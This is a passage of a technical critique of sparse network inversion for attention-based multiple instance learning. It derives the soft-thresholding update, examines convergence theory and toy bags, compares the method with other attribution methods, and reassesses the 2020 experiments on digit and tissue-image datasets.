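Both terms are sums over pixels, and no term involves two pixels at once. A problem with thousands of variables therefore splits into thousands of problems with one variable each:

$$\min_{u_i}\;\tfrac12(u_i-z_i)^2+\eta\lambda|u_i|$$

If the solution is positive, then $|u_i|=u_i$ and the derivative is $u_i-z_i+\eta\lambda$. Setting it to zero gives $u_i=z_i-\eta\lambda$, which is positive only if $z_i>\eta\lambda$. If the solution is negative, the same calculation gives $u_i=z_i+\eta\lambda$, which requires $z_i<-\eta\lambda$.

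When $z_i$ lies between $-\eta\lambda$ and $\eta\lambda$, neither of these applies. The slope is then $-z_i+\eta\lambda\ge0$ just to the right of zero and $-z_i-\eta\lambda\le0$ just to the left. Moving in either direction cannot lower the cost, so the minimum is at exactly zero. Putting the cases together gives soft-thresholding:

$$S_{\eta\lambda}(z_i)=\begin{cases}z_i-\eta\lambda & \text{if } z_i>\eta\lambda\\ 0 & \text{if } |z_i|\le\eta\lambda\\ z_i+\eta\lambda & \text{if } z_i<-\eta\lambda\end{cases}$$

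Soft-thresholding sets every value within $\eta\lambda$ of zero to exactly zero, whereas gradient descent reaches zero only if an update happens to land there. If the penalty used the squares of the pixels, $\lambda u_i^2$ instead of $\lambda|u_i|$, the solution would be $z_i/(1+2\eta\lambda)$, which is closer to zero than $z_i$ but equals zero only if $z_i$ does.

Combettes and Pesquet, in *Proximal Splitting Methods in Signal Processing*, call the gradient step the forward step and the exact step on the penalty the backward step. They define the backward step for any convex penalty by substituting that penalty for the L1 term in the small problem. If the penalty is zero inside a permitted region and infinite outside it, the backward step moves $z$ to the nearest permitted point. Clipping and soft-thresholding are therefore both backward steps, for different penalties.

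### Why clipping afterwards is exact

The derivation above ignored the small problem's constraint that pixels must stay between 0 and 1. To enforce it, Shin and colleagues apply soft-thresholding first and then clip. This gives the right result here, although solving a problem without its constraint and then moving the answer into the permitted region generally does not.

For a single pixel, the cost $\tfrac12(u_i-z_i)^2+\eta\lambda|u_i|$ falls as $u_i$ increases to the minimizer, then rises. If the minimizer is above 1, the cost falls all the way from 0 to 1, so the best permitted value is 1. If it is below 0, the cost rises over that whole range, so the best permitted value is 0. Clipping the minimizer to $[0,1]$ gives these values. Because the pixels don't interact, clipping each pixel's minimizer separately gives the best permitted image.

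Chaux, Pesquet and Pustelnik (2008), in *Nested iterative algorithms for convex constrained image recovery problems*, prove this for any penalty that treats each variable separately and any constraint that gives each variable its own interval. They also give counterexamples for when either condition fails. In one version of their first example, the penalty is $\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)^2$, both variables must lie between −1 and 1, and the gradient step gives $z=(2,4)$. Without the constraint, the solution is $(0,2)$, which clipping turns into $(0,1)$. The true solution is $(0.5,1)$, because lowering $u_2$ to 1 raises the best value of $u_1$, which clipping leaves at 0. Handling a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels in the backward step would cause the same problem.

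For pixels between 0 and 1, the two operations reduce to one short formula, which Chu, in *Proximal gradient descent*, derives directly:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\min\{\max\{0,\;x_i-\eta g_i-\eta\lambda\},\;1\}$$

Proximal theory is therefore not strictly necessary here. When no pixel can be negative, $|x_i|$ equals $x_i$, so the penalty has slope $\lambda$ everywhere, including at zero. Ordinary gradient descent on the loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the pixels, followed by clipping, gives exactly the same update. The corner of $|x_i|$ at zero matters if the inputs can be negative, as when a program subtracts the average training image from every input.

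### One update by hand

Take a step size of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, so the threshold is 0.1. One update does the following to five pixels:

| Pixel | Loss gradient | After the gradient step | After soft-thresholding | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −3 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

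A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel lowers the loss. The pixel with value 0.80 has a negative gradient larger in magnitude than the penalty weight, so it grows. The pixel with value 0.30 has a negative gradient equal in magnitude to the penalty weight, so it doesn't change. The pixel with value 0.05 has no effect on the loss, so the update sets it to zero.

The last row shows that a pixel's value can also increase from zero. Whether a pixel brightens depends on its gradient, not its current value, so the search, unlike a mask, can add evidence missing from the original image. To the extent that this happens, a patch's new attention score describes what the model would respond to in a modified patch, which is weaker evidence about the original prediction.

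Among pixels that don't affect the loss, brighter ones also take longer to fade. Each update lowers such a pixel by 0.1, so one that starts at 0.80 needs eight updates to reach zero and one that starts at 0.05 needs one. If the search stops after four updates, the brighter pixel is still at 0.40, although it matters no more than the darker one.

### The missing step size

The update that Shin and colleagues print is slightly different from the one derived above:

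$$X^{t+1}=S_\lambda\big(X^t-\eta\nabla\ell(X^t)\big)$$

The shrinkage step of the 2020 algorithm moves every value towards zero by $\lambda$, whereas the standard threshold is $\eta\lambda$, the step size times the weight. Beck and Teboulle use the standard threshold, and so does the textbook chapter *The Proximal Gradient Method*. The sparse learning rule of Langford and colleagues also scales the shrinkage by the step size. But the printed algorithm of Dhurandhar and colleagues leaves out the step size, as the 2020 algorithm does.

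With the numbers from the example, the printed rule would subtract 1 instead of 0.1. The five pixels would become 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0. The rule is still a valid proximal gradient step, but for another objective. A threshold of $\lambda$ equals the standard threshold $\eta\lambda'$ when $\lambda'=\lambda/\eta$, so the update in fact minimises

$$\ell(X)+\frac{\lambda}{\eta}\lVert X\rVert_1$$

In the example, the effective penalty weight is 10, so a pixel needs a gradient of −10 rather than −1 to keep its brightness.

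If $\lambda$ is the amount of shrinkage per update, the strength of the penalty also depends on the step size. The same $\lambda$ gives a penalty ten times stronger when the step size is ten times smaller, so reducing the step size to follow the loss more accurately also makes the result sparser. The algorithm still runs well, and someone who tunes $\lambda$ by trial and error may not notice the difference, but the stated objective no longer describes what the algorithm does. Shin and colleagues used step sizes of 0.0001 or less, so if their code follows the printed formula, the effective penalty was at least 10,000 times the stated weight.

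Reproducing the method therefore requires knowing which rule the original code used. With the published values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$, a standard proximal gradient routine would make the penalty so weak that the result would be close to network inversion with no penalty.

### What convergence theory guarantees

Beck and Teboulle prove that the proximal gradient method finds the best possible solution under two main conditions. First, the loss and the penalty must be convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. A convex function has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. Second, the gradient of the loss must not change too quickly. There has to be a constant $C$ such that

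$$\lVert\nabla\ell(x)-\nabla\ell(y)\rVert_2\le C\lVert x-y\rVert_2$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$. With a step size of $1/C$, the objective after $k$ updates satisfies

$$L(x^k)-L(x^*)\le\frac{C\,\lVert x^0-x^*\rVert_2^2}{2k}$$

where $x^0$ is the starting point and $x^*$ is a solution. Doubling the number of updates halves the largest possible error. Combettes and Pesquet add that the images themselves, and not only the values of the objective, converge to a solution for any fixed step size below $2/C$.

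The two-input unit meets these conditions. Its loss is convex, and $C$ is a quarter of the sum of the squared weights, $(2^2+1^2)/4=1.25$, so the bound covers step sizes up to 0.8. For $\lambda=0.7$, the search starts at $(1,1)$ and the minimum is at $(1,0)$. With a step size of 0.8, the bound after $k$ updates is $0.625/k$, so after 100 updates the objective is at most about 0.006 above its minimum.

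Shin and colleagues use the basic method, which can be slow even for convex problems. For such problems, FISTA, the accelerated version that Dhurandhar and colleagues used, has an error bound that shrinks with the square of the number of updates. When Beck and Teboulle used both methods to sharpen a blurred photograph, the basic method had a worse objective value after 1,000 updates than FISTA had after 100.

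A deep network meets neither condition. Convexity fails, for example, with a bag of two patches with one pixel each and a model whose score is $s=6\max(x_1,x_2)-3$, a simple form of the OR rule. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have a loss of 0.05, but their midpoint, $(0.5,0.5)$, has a loss of 0.69. The loss is higher between two equally good points, so it cannot be convex. With $\lambda=0.2$ and small steps, a search from $(0.6,0.5)$ ends at $(1,0)$, while a search from $(0.5,0.6)$ ends at $(0,1)$. Both are minima, and the search's result depends on which patch starts out slightly brighter.

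The second condition fails because of the activation function. Outside the attention layers, Shin and colleagues' networks use ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two almost identical images on either side of such a jump can have quite different gradients, so no constant $C$ satisfies the condition for all pairs.

Weaker guarantees exist without convexity. According to *The Proximal Gradient Method*, if the gradient condition holds and the step size is below $2/C$, no update raises the objective. Any image that the search keeps returning to, ever more closely, is then a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective at first order. That point may be a local minimum much worse than the best solution. Even these weaker guarantees do not apply directly to ReLU networks.

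*Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018) extends convergence guarantees to deep networks built from standard components, including ReLU. The guarantees are again only for convergence to stationary points, and they require step sizes that shrink towards zero, while Shin and colleagues keep theirs fixed. Shrinking the step size $\eta$ in their printed update would do harm, because the threshold would stay at $\lambda$ while the gradient steps became smaller. The effective penalty, $\lambda/\eta$, would then grow without limit and eventually turn every pixel black.

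In practice, the algorithm makes a fixed number of updates and uses the resulting image. With a deep network, the starting point and the number of updates can determine which patches stay bright, so they are part of the definition of the attribution. If the problem were convex, they would affect only how close the search gets to the best value of the objective.

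## Which instances the updates strengthen, compared with saliency, attention and removal

Shin and colleagues write that inversion strengthens the parts of a bag that make it positive, so the attention scores of the key instances grow. Whether that happens depends on the gradient of the model's score with respect to each patch's pixels. They do not derive this gradient, but a short calculation from the model's formulas shows that the updates strengthen some key instances and weaken others.

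### The direct term and the attention term

The bag's score before conversion to a probability is still $s=\sum_j a_jv_j$. Changing a pixel in patch $k$ can change this score through the patch's evidence $v_k$ and through its raw attention score $e_k$. The chain rule combines the two derivatives already used to describe training, $a_k$ and $a_k(v_k-s)$:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{k,i}}=a_k\left[\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial x_{k,i}}+(v_k-s)\,\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial x_{k,i}}\right]$$

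The first part in the brackets is the direct term, which measures how much brightening the pixel makes the patch look more or less like cancer. The second is the attention term. As in training, drawing attention to a patch raises the score only if the patch has more evidence than the current weighted average, $s$.

For the attention network of Ilse and colleagues, one can write out both terms at the level of the embedding $h_k$:

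$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_k}=a_k\Big[u+(v_k-s)\,V^\top\big(w\odot(1-\tanh^2(Vh_k))\big)\Big]$$

The direct term pushes every patch's embedding in the same direction, $u$, the classifier's weights. The attention term pushes each embedding in a direction that raises or lowers the patch's attention, and this term shrinks when the $\tanh$ values are near −1 or 1.

The same structure appears in other attention models. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives a gradient with these two terms for a text classifier with a single attention layer. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) compares the attention term with a reinforcement learning rule that makes an action more likely only if its reward exceeds the average.

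Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, describe a feedback loop during training. A position that reduces the loss more than average gains attention, and the extra attention makes its next update larger, which makes it even more useful. Inversion holds the weights fixed, but a similar loop can act on the pixels.

### Bag A: inversion breaks a tie

Two invented bags, each with three patches, illustrate the possible outcomes. Each patch in bag A has only two values, its evidence and a trigger, both between 0 and 1. The trigger is a feature that attracts attention without being evidence, and the raw attention score is 5 times its value.

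| Patch | Evidence | Trigger | Attention | Derivative of $s$ in the evidence | Derivative of $s$ in the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, key | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 2, key | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| 3, background | 0 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 | −0.17 |

Patch 2 has the strongest evidence in the bag but gets no more attention than the background. It is above the weighted average of 0.77, so raising its trigger raises the score, while patch 3 is far below the average, so lowering its trigger raises the score. Inversion therefore separates the two patches, which their attention weights do not distinguish.

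The derivatives with respect to the evidence are less helpful. They equal the attention scores, so they are positive for every patch, including the background. If the penalty is weak enough, the search will add evidence to patch 3 that the original image did not contain.

### Bag B: inversion weakens a key instance

In bag B, each patch has a single value that serves as both evidence and trigger. The values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the first two patches are key instances. Attention is about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the weighted average is 0.83. The derivative for patch $k$ is now

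$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k}=a_k\big[1+5(x_k-s)\big]$$

which gives about 1.07, −0.03 and −0.04. Brightening patch 2 makes it look more like a tumour, but it also takes attention away from the better patch, and the loss outweighs the gain. A patch gets a positive derivative only if its value is above $s-0.2$, or 0.63 here, and patch 2 just misses.

Running the search to the end makes this worse. Patch 1 brightens to its maximum of 1, which raises the average further, and the other two patches fade to zero. Before the search, patch 2 had a rescaled attention score of 0.21 and would have passed a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2. Afterwards its score is 0, so plain attention was better at detecting patch 2. Removing the L1 penalty would only delay this result, because the derivative of patch 2 is negative even without the penalty.

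A real patch is somewhere between these two cases. The model computes evidence and attention from the same embedding. They can use the same features or different ones, depending on the weights $u$, $V$ and $w$. The more their features overlap, the more the bag behaves like bag B.

### How a weaker instance can catch up

With one value per patch, the leading patch always has the largest derivative, so it pulls further ahead for as long as it can grow. A weaker key instance can catch up only when the leader reaches the upper limit on pixel values. Suppose bag B started at 1, 0.85 and 0.1 instead. The leader is then already at its limit, and patch 2 is close enough to the average to have a positive derivative. What happens to it depends on the penalty weight:

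| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Values at the end of the search | Rescaled attention of patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1, 0.85, 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

With the weaker penalty, the method strengthens both key instances equally and removes the background, as Shin and colleagues intended. With the stronger penalty, it loses a key instance that a threshold of 0.4, applied before the search, would have caught. Clipping makes the good result possible in this example. In a real network, the $\tanh$ in the attention layer can have a similar effect, since a patch whose $\tanh$ values are near their limits can hardly raise its raw score any further.

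### Instances with little attention get small gradients

Both terms of the gradient are multiplied by $a_k$, which also makes neglected patches count for less in training. Ilse and colleagues considered this an advantage when there is little data, but it is a serious drawback for inversion, which is meant to recover key instances that attention neglected.

Suppose ten of the 400 patches in a bag receive 85% of the attention, the share that Zhang and colleagues measured on tissue slides. The ten average 0.085 each and the other 390 average 0.0004, so if the patches are otherwise similar, their gradients differ by a factor of about 220. A tumour patch with low attention might need hundreds of updates to change as much as a high-attention patch does in one.

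The penalty is the same in every patch, so a pixel grows only if $(1-P)\,\partial s/\partial x_{k,i}$ exceeds $\lambda$. In bag A, $1-P$ is 0.32, so the trigger of patch 1 grows if $\lambda$ is below 0.046, but the trigger of patch 2 grows only if $\lambda$ is below 0.009. If $\lambda$ is between these values, the trigger of patch 2 fades along with the background, but more slowly.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) got better results from a similar idea in *Anti-Adversarially Manipulated Attributions for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation and Object Localization*. They also alter an image to raise a trained classifier's score, so that its heatmap covers more of an object than the most distinctive part. On 100 images, both the strong and weak parts of the heatmap grew, but the weak parts grew by a larger factor.

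However, their classifier, unlike an attention model, averages all positions in the image equally, so with $N$ positions the derivative of the score with respect to the evidence at any position is $1/N$. Low attention does not hold back weak parts, and they do not compete with strong parts for attention. The method's success on this classifier is therefore only limited evidence that inversion will help an attention model.

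Lee and colleagues also found that raising the score too far can activate irrelevant regions and make strong regions unreasonably strong, problems that resemble those in bags A and B. They added one term to the objective to suppress the scores of other classes and another to limit regions whose heatmap values are already high. They also summed the heatmaps from all the steps to reduce noise from the late ones. Shin and colleagues use only the final image, and only the penalty and the upper limit on pixel values in their objective restrain the leading patch.

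### Sparsity and the search for every key instance

The L1 penalty favors small explanations, but key instance detection requires an explanation that includes every key instance. These requirements conflict under the OR assumption, because a single key instance is enough for a positive label.

In the altered version of bag B, a second key instance barely reduces the loss. Keeping patch 2, which changes the end point in the table from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), raises the score only from 0.987 to 0.997, because a weighted average hardly changes when a second patch agrees with the first. The loss falls by 0.0027, but the penalty rises by $\lambda$, so the objective is lower with a single key instance for any $\lambda$ above 0.0027.

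This includes the run with $\lambda=0.02$ that found both. It ended at an objective value of 0.354, and dropping patch 2 would have lowered the objective to 0.337. Gradient steps could not reach that lower value because the objective first rises as patch 2 begins to fade. The search gave the right answer for key instance detection because it got stuck at a local minimum, whereas a better optimiser would have dropped patch 2.

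Real slides often contain redundant evidence too. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) found at least two non-overlapping sufficient subsets on 73% of the slides in one test. If the penalty is strong enough, a search for the smallest explanation will tend to return only one of them.

When the optimum is incomplete, it matters when the search stops. In the following run on bag A, the evidence and triggers can both change, the step size is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.005:

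| Updates | Attention, patch 1 | Attention, patch 2 | Attention, patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| 12 | 0.973 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 60 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The first update raises the evidence of patch 1 to its limit. The weighted average rises to 0.97, which is more than the evidence in patch 2, so patch 2's trigger starts to shrink. Patch 3's trigger shrinks faster, and after 12 updates patch 2 has three times as much attention as the background. By then patch 3's trigger is gone, while patch 2's keeps shrinking. By update 60, patches 2 and 3 are tied again.

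Stopping after 12 updates preserves the improved ranking but leaves patch 2 undetected. Its rescaled score is only 0.014, far below 0.1, the lowest threshold that Shin and colleagues tried. The softmax and the rescaling made this patch's original attention score too low to detect, and they do the same after inversion. Without labels for individual patches, there is also no obvious way to tell from the run that 12 updates were better than 60.

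### The same bag under other methods

Other attribution methods measure different things about the same bag. In the table below, $K$ is the number of patches, and all scores except those for sparse inversion refer to bag A before it was altered.

| Method | Question | Scores for patches 1, 2 and 3 | Network passes | Shows evidence against the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | How strongly does the score respond to a small change in the patch? | 0.91, 0.045, 0.17 | 1 forward, 1 backward | No, because it discards the sign |
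| Attention | How much weight does the patch get in the average? | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 1 forward | No |
| Attention times evidence | How much does the patch add to the score? | 0.73, 0.04, 0 | 1 forward | Yes |
| Removal | How much does the score fall without the patch? | 0.32, 0.01, −0.04 | $K+1$ forward | Yes |
| Isolation | What is the score of the patch alone? | 0.8, 0.9, 0 | $K$ forward | Only before conversion to a probability |
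| Sparse inversion, 12 updates | How much attention does the patch get once the bag has been altered? | 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 | 13 forward, 12 backward | No |

Gradient saliency ranks the background above a key instance. The score responds strongly but negatively to the trigger of patch 3, and taking the absolute value hides the sign. Keeping the sign and multiplying each derivative by the input value gives 0.86, 0.05 and −0.05, which orders the patches sensibly with the same amount of computation.

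Attention is computed without changing the bag, so it cannot show how the prediction would change if the bag were different. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that the patches with the most attention may not be enough to reproduce the prediction, and that the remaining patches may also predict the label.

Multiplying attention by evidence adds information that attention alone lacks. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, use layer-wise relevance propagation with a rule that holds the attention scores fixed, which in effect drops the attention term. When the classifier is a single layer without a constant term, their rule gives each patch exactly $a_kv_k$, and these contributions add up to the bag's score. Lopardo and colleagues prove that for long texts, LIME's scores also depend mainly on this product, minus its value for the token that replaces a deleted word.

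The product separates patches 2 and 3 of bag A without any search. In bag B it gives 0.72, 0.11 and 0.001, so the second key instance gets a small positive score instead of being pushed towards zero. The product still understates a key instance with a small attention score, however strong the evidence is.

### Removing and isolating instances

Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed removal and isolation for bag-level models. Neither method needs a baseline value. For the attention model, the effect of removal has a simple formula. Taking patch $k$ out leaves the other attention scores in the same proportions, so each of them is divided by $1-a_k$, and the score falls by

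$$s-s_{-k}=\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(v_k-s)$$

This is the derivative with respect to the raw attention score, divided by $1-a_k$, so removal always has the same sign as the attention term of the gradient. It also has the same weakness, because it can count a key instance as evidence against cancer. For example, removing patch 2 from bag B raises the score from 0.83 to 0.89.

Early and colleagues also warn that removal can miss a redundant key instance. It nearly misses patch 2 of bag A, whose removal lowers the score by only 0.006.

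Isolation measures a patch's evidence directly, because a patch on its own gets all the attention. It is the only method in the table that ranks patch 2 of bag A first, and it also ranks both key instances of bag B above the background. In these two examples, it suits key instance detection better than sparse inversion does. It explains the original prediction less faithfully, since patch 2 had only 4.5% of the attention in the full bag. It also misses interactions, because if a label requires two different kinds of patch, neither will produce it alone.

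Early and colleagues note that isolation cannot provide evidence against a class, because the model's output for a single instance is never negative. That is true of a probability, but the score before conversion to a probability can be negative, so for this model one could use the score's sign after subtracting any constant in the classifier. They also suggest averaging the results of removal and isolation. On the scores of bag A, this gives 0.56, 0.45 and −0.02, with both key instances well above the background.

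### Computation

The pass counts in the table overstate the work needed to isolate or remove patches. A pass on an isolated patch processes only that patch, so isolating every patch takes about as much work as one pass on the whole bag. Removing each patch in turn would take far more if every pass recomputed the embeddings. In the attention model, however, a patch's embedding does not depend on the rest of the bag, so one can compute all the embeddings once and get every removal effect from the formula above.

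This shortcut does not work for models in which patches influence one another, so removal needs a new calculation for each patch. Early and colleagues also developed a method that removes many different combinations of instances and fits a linear model to the results, which captures interactions better. The computation it requires grows with the square of the bag size. Hense and colleagues consider that infeasible for tissue slides, which often have more than 10,000 patches.

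Sparse inversion has no such shortcut, even with the simple attention model, because every update changes the pixels and the network has to process all the patches again, forwards and backwards. Shin and colleagues used 100 or 200 updates per bag, and 1,000 for inversion without the penalty. Current slide models would require even more computation. According to Hense and colleagues, they often compute the embeddings with a large pretrained network whose weights are frozen, and inversion down to the pixels would have to run that network backwards at every update.

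### Evidence against the label

Hense and colleagues give an example where negative evidence matters. They trained a model to predict from a slide whether a head and neck tumour is positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), and it classified one positive slide as negative. Their heatmap showed evidence for the virus at the edge of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a high density of lymphocytes at the edge, which is a known but not universal sign of HPV infection. Heatmaps based on attention and isolation did not explain the model's error.

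Sparse inversion would have produced no heatmap for this slide, because the algorithm stops when the model predicts a negative label. Even for a positive bag, its final output is a set of attention scores, which cannot be negative. The signs of the gradient during the search contain some information about opposing evidence, but they can be misleading. In bag B, the derivative is negative for the second key instance as well as for the background.

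## The 2020 experiments and what they leave untested

Shin and colleagues tested sparse network inversion on one artificial dataset and two sets of microscope images. Training used only the bag labels, but all three datasets also have labels for individual instances, so the researchers could check how many key instances the method found.

### The three datasets

In the artificial dataset, each bag is a 20 × 20 grid of handwritten digits from MNIST, and a bag is positive if it contains at least one 9. Shin and colleagues chose 9 because it is easy to confuse with other digits.

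A bag needs only one 9 to be positive, but positive bags contain about 41 each, or 10.2% of their instances, which is close to the share of 9s in MNIST. The chance that 400 randomly drawn digits include no 9 is less than one in $10^{18}$, so the negative bags must come from a draw that left the 9s out. The model therefore had to distinguish bags with about 41 nines from bags with none, which is much easier than detecting a single 9. It could also label every bag correctly without using most of the 9s.

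The colon dataset has 100 images of 500 × 500 pixels, stained with the usual purple and pink dyes. Its creators marked 29,756 cell nuclei and recorded the cell type for 22,444 of them. The instances are patches of 27 × 27 pixels, and an image is positive if it contains at least one epithelial nucleus. Shin and colleagues chose this cell type because it is closely related to colon cancer. Healthy colon tissue also has epithelial cells, however, so a positive label does not necessarily mean cancer. In positive images, 53.5% of the instances are key instances.

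The breast dataset has 58 images of 896 × 768 pixels, and an image is positive if it contains cancer cells. Shin and colleagues cut each image into 672 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and discarded those that were at least 75% white. Twenty-six of the images are positive, and 8.5% of their patches are key instances.

### Bag labels

Shin and colleagues used Ilse and colleagues' attention model with its original architecture and optimiser. For comparison, they trained two models that score each instance separately and take the maximum or the mean as the bag's score. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the bags are divided into ten parts and each part is used to test a model trained on the other nine, and ran each experiment five times. They drew the training and test digits from separate sets.

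The three models had the following accuracy on bag labels:

| Dataset | Maximum of instance scores | Mean of instance scores | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.804 ± 0.232 | 0.708 ± 0.095 | 0.996 ± 0.008 |
| Colon | 0.868 ± 0.025 | 0.798 ± 0.023 | 0.909 ± 0.020 |
| Breast | 0.536 ± 0.062 | 0.612 ± 0.038 | 0.718 ± 0.054 |

Shin and colleagues describe the numbers after the ± signs as standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations. Five accuracies between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.804 have a standard error of at most 0.20, and the reported number is 0.232. Three nearly perfect runs and two at chance would give roughly 0.804 ± 0.232, so the maximum model may have failed to learn the digit task at all in some runs.

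On breast tissue, the maximum model was right slightly less often than always answering "no cancer" would be (55.2%). Yet it was the only instance-scoring model that Shin and colleagues included in the tests of key instance detection. They chose it over the mean model for its higher bag accuracy, but on breast tissue the mean model's accuracy was higher.

The 2020 paper also reports that sparse inversion maintains the attention model's accuracy on bags. This is true by construction rather than an experimental result, because the attention model labels each bag before the search begins. The accuracies in the last column apply to plain attention, plain inversion and sparse inversion.

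### Key instances

Shin and colleagues measured key instance detection by the F1 score. Precision is the share of marked instances that are key instances, recall is the share of key instances that the method marks, and

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The paper gives the F1 scores only as graphs, one for each dataset, with the penalty weight $\lambda$ on the horizontal axis. It reports that both forms of inversion detected key instances better than plain attention did, and that the sparse form brought a significant improvement. It reports no statistical test, so "significant" can only mean large.

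Judging an F1 score requires knowing what a trivial method would score. If a fraction $q$ of the instances are key instances, marking every instance as key gives precision $q$ and recall 1, so the F1 score is $2q/(1+q)$. The table below compares this baseline with the highest value labelled on each graph's vertical axis, which is a rough upper limit on every method's score.

| Dataset | Key instances in positive bags | F1 from marking every instance | Highest value on the axis |
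|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.2% | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Colon | 53.5% | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Breast | 8.5% | 0.16 | 0.3 |

On the colon images, marking every patch as key gives an F1 score of 0.70 without using the image at all. If attention marked only a quarter of the key patches and made no mistakes, it would score 0.40. Any change that makes the model mark more patches will tend to raise a score that low, even if the extra patches are no better than random. A gain on the colon images is therefore weak evidence that inversion finds the right patches, unless the final score is clearly above 0.70.

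The digits are a better test, because marking everything scores only 0.19. On breast tissue, marking everything also scores low, but so do the methods. A method with an F1 score of 0.3 and a recall of one half would be little help to a pathologist, because nearly four out of five patches it marked would contain no cancer.

Shin and colleagues do not specify whether their F1 score includes positive bags that the model classified as negative. The algorithm marks nothing in such a bag, so if these bags are included, all their key instances count as missed. With a bag accuracy of 0.718 on breast tissue, this could lower the score considerably. If they are excluded, the score covers only bags that the model classified correctly.

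### How far the updates can move a pixel

Inversion strengthens a pixel only if the gradient steps raise it by more than the penalty lowers it. Shin and colleagues do not compare these two effects, but a reader can do so from their published settings.

The update formula as printed leaves the step size $\eta$ out of the threshold, so the penalty lowers a pixel by $\lambda$ at every update and can darken it by $T\lambda$ over $T$ updates. A steady loss gradient of size 1 moves the pixel by $T\eta$ over the same number of updates.

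| Dataset | $T$ | $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Darkening, $T\lambda$ | Movement from a gradient of 1, $T\eta$ | Gradient needed to stop the darkening, $\lambda/\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 to 0.003 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.02 | 5 to 30 |
| Colon | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 to 0.0024 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 0.002 | 40 to 240 |
| Breast | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.003 to 0.006 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 30 to 60 |

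Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a darkening of 0.6 turns a white pixel dark grey and most others black. On the digits, a steady gradient of 1 towards brightening a pixel would restore only 0.02 of that 0.6.

Even a gradient of 1 is a generous assumption. If the model classifies a bag as positive when its probability is at least 0.5, the loss starts at 0.69 at most. Moving a pixel by 0.02 against a gradient of 1 lowers the loss by 0.02. Ignoring the effect of the darkening on the loss, only about 35 of the 313,600 pixels in a bag of 400 digits could keep up such a gradient for the whole run.

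Shin and colleagues do not publish the gradients, but nearly every pixel probably faded at nearly the same rate, which would make the altered bag little more than a darker copy of the original. Small changes can still add up when they all push the score in the same direction, which is how imperceptible noise can change a network's classification. The gradient steps may therefore have affected the attention scores even if the changes were too small to see.

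The code may instead have used the standard threshold, $\eta\lambda$. The penalty would then darken a pixel by at most 0.00006 over the whole run on any of the datasets, less than a sixtieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. That would have practically no effect, so any advantage of sparse inversion over plain inversion would have to come from other differences between them.

### Why darkening alone might help

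Darkening every pixel equally gives the model no information about which instances are key. It can nevertheless raise the F1 score by making the attention scores less uneven. Recall the image with three tumour patches, in which the model ranked all three above the healthy patches but the rescaled attention of the weaker two was low. Suppose that darkening the image halves every raw score:

| Patch | Raw score | Rescaled attention | Rescaled attention with raw scores halved |
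|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious tumour | 4.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B, less obvious tumour | 2.5 | 0.209 | 0.390 |
| C, subtle tumour | 1.5 | 0.065 | 0.175 |
| D, E and F, healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Originally, the best of the five thresholds finds patches A and B, for an F1 score of 0.8. Halving the raw scores doesn't change the ranking, but a threshold of 0.1 now finds all three tumours, for an F1 score of 1. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2 would have the same effect.

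Something like this could well happen with the digits, which are white on black. Darkening leaves the background unchanged and makes the strokes dimmer and thinner. A dimmer digit usually produces a weaker response in the network, which brings the raw scores closer together. How much closer depends on the network, and darkening might also improve or worsen the ranking.

One could test this by subtracting the same amount from every pixel, setting negative values to zero, and running the attention model on the result, but Shin and colleagues report no such control. The control is equivalent to the sparse inversion algorithm with the gradient set to zero, and it takes a single forward pass. If it raised the F1 score as much as sparse inversion does, the search would be unnecessary.

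Darkening cannot explain all of their results, though, because they report that plain inversion, which has no penalty, also improved on attention. At most, darkening explains the sparse version's further gain.

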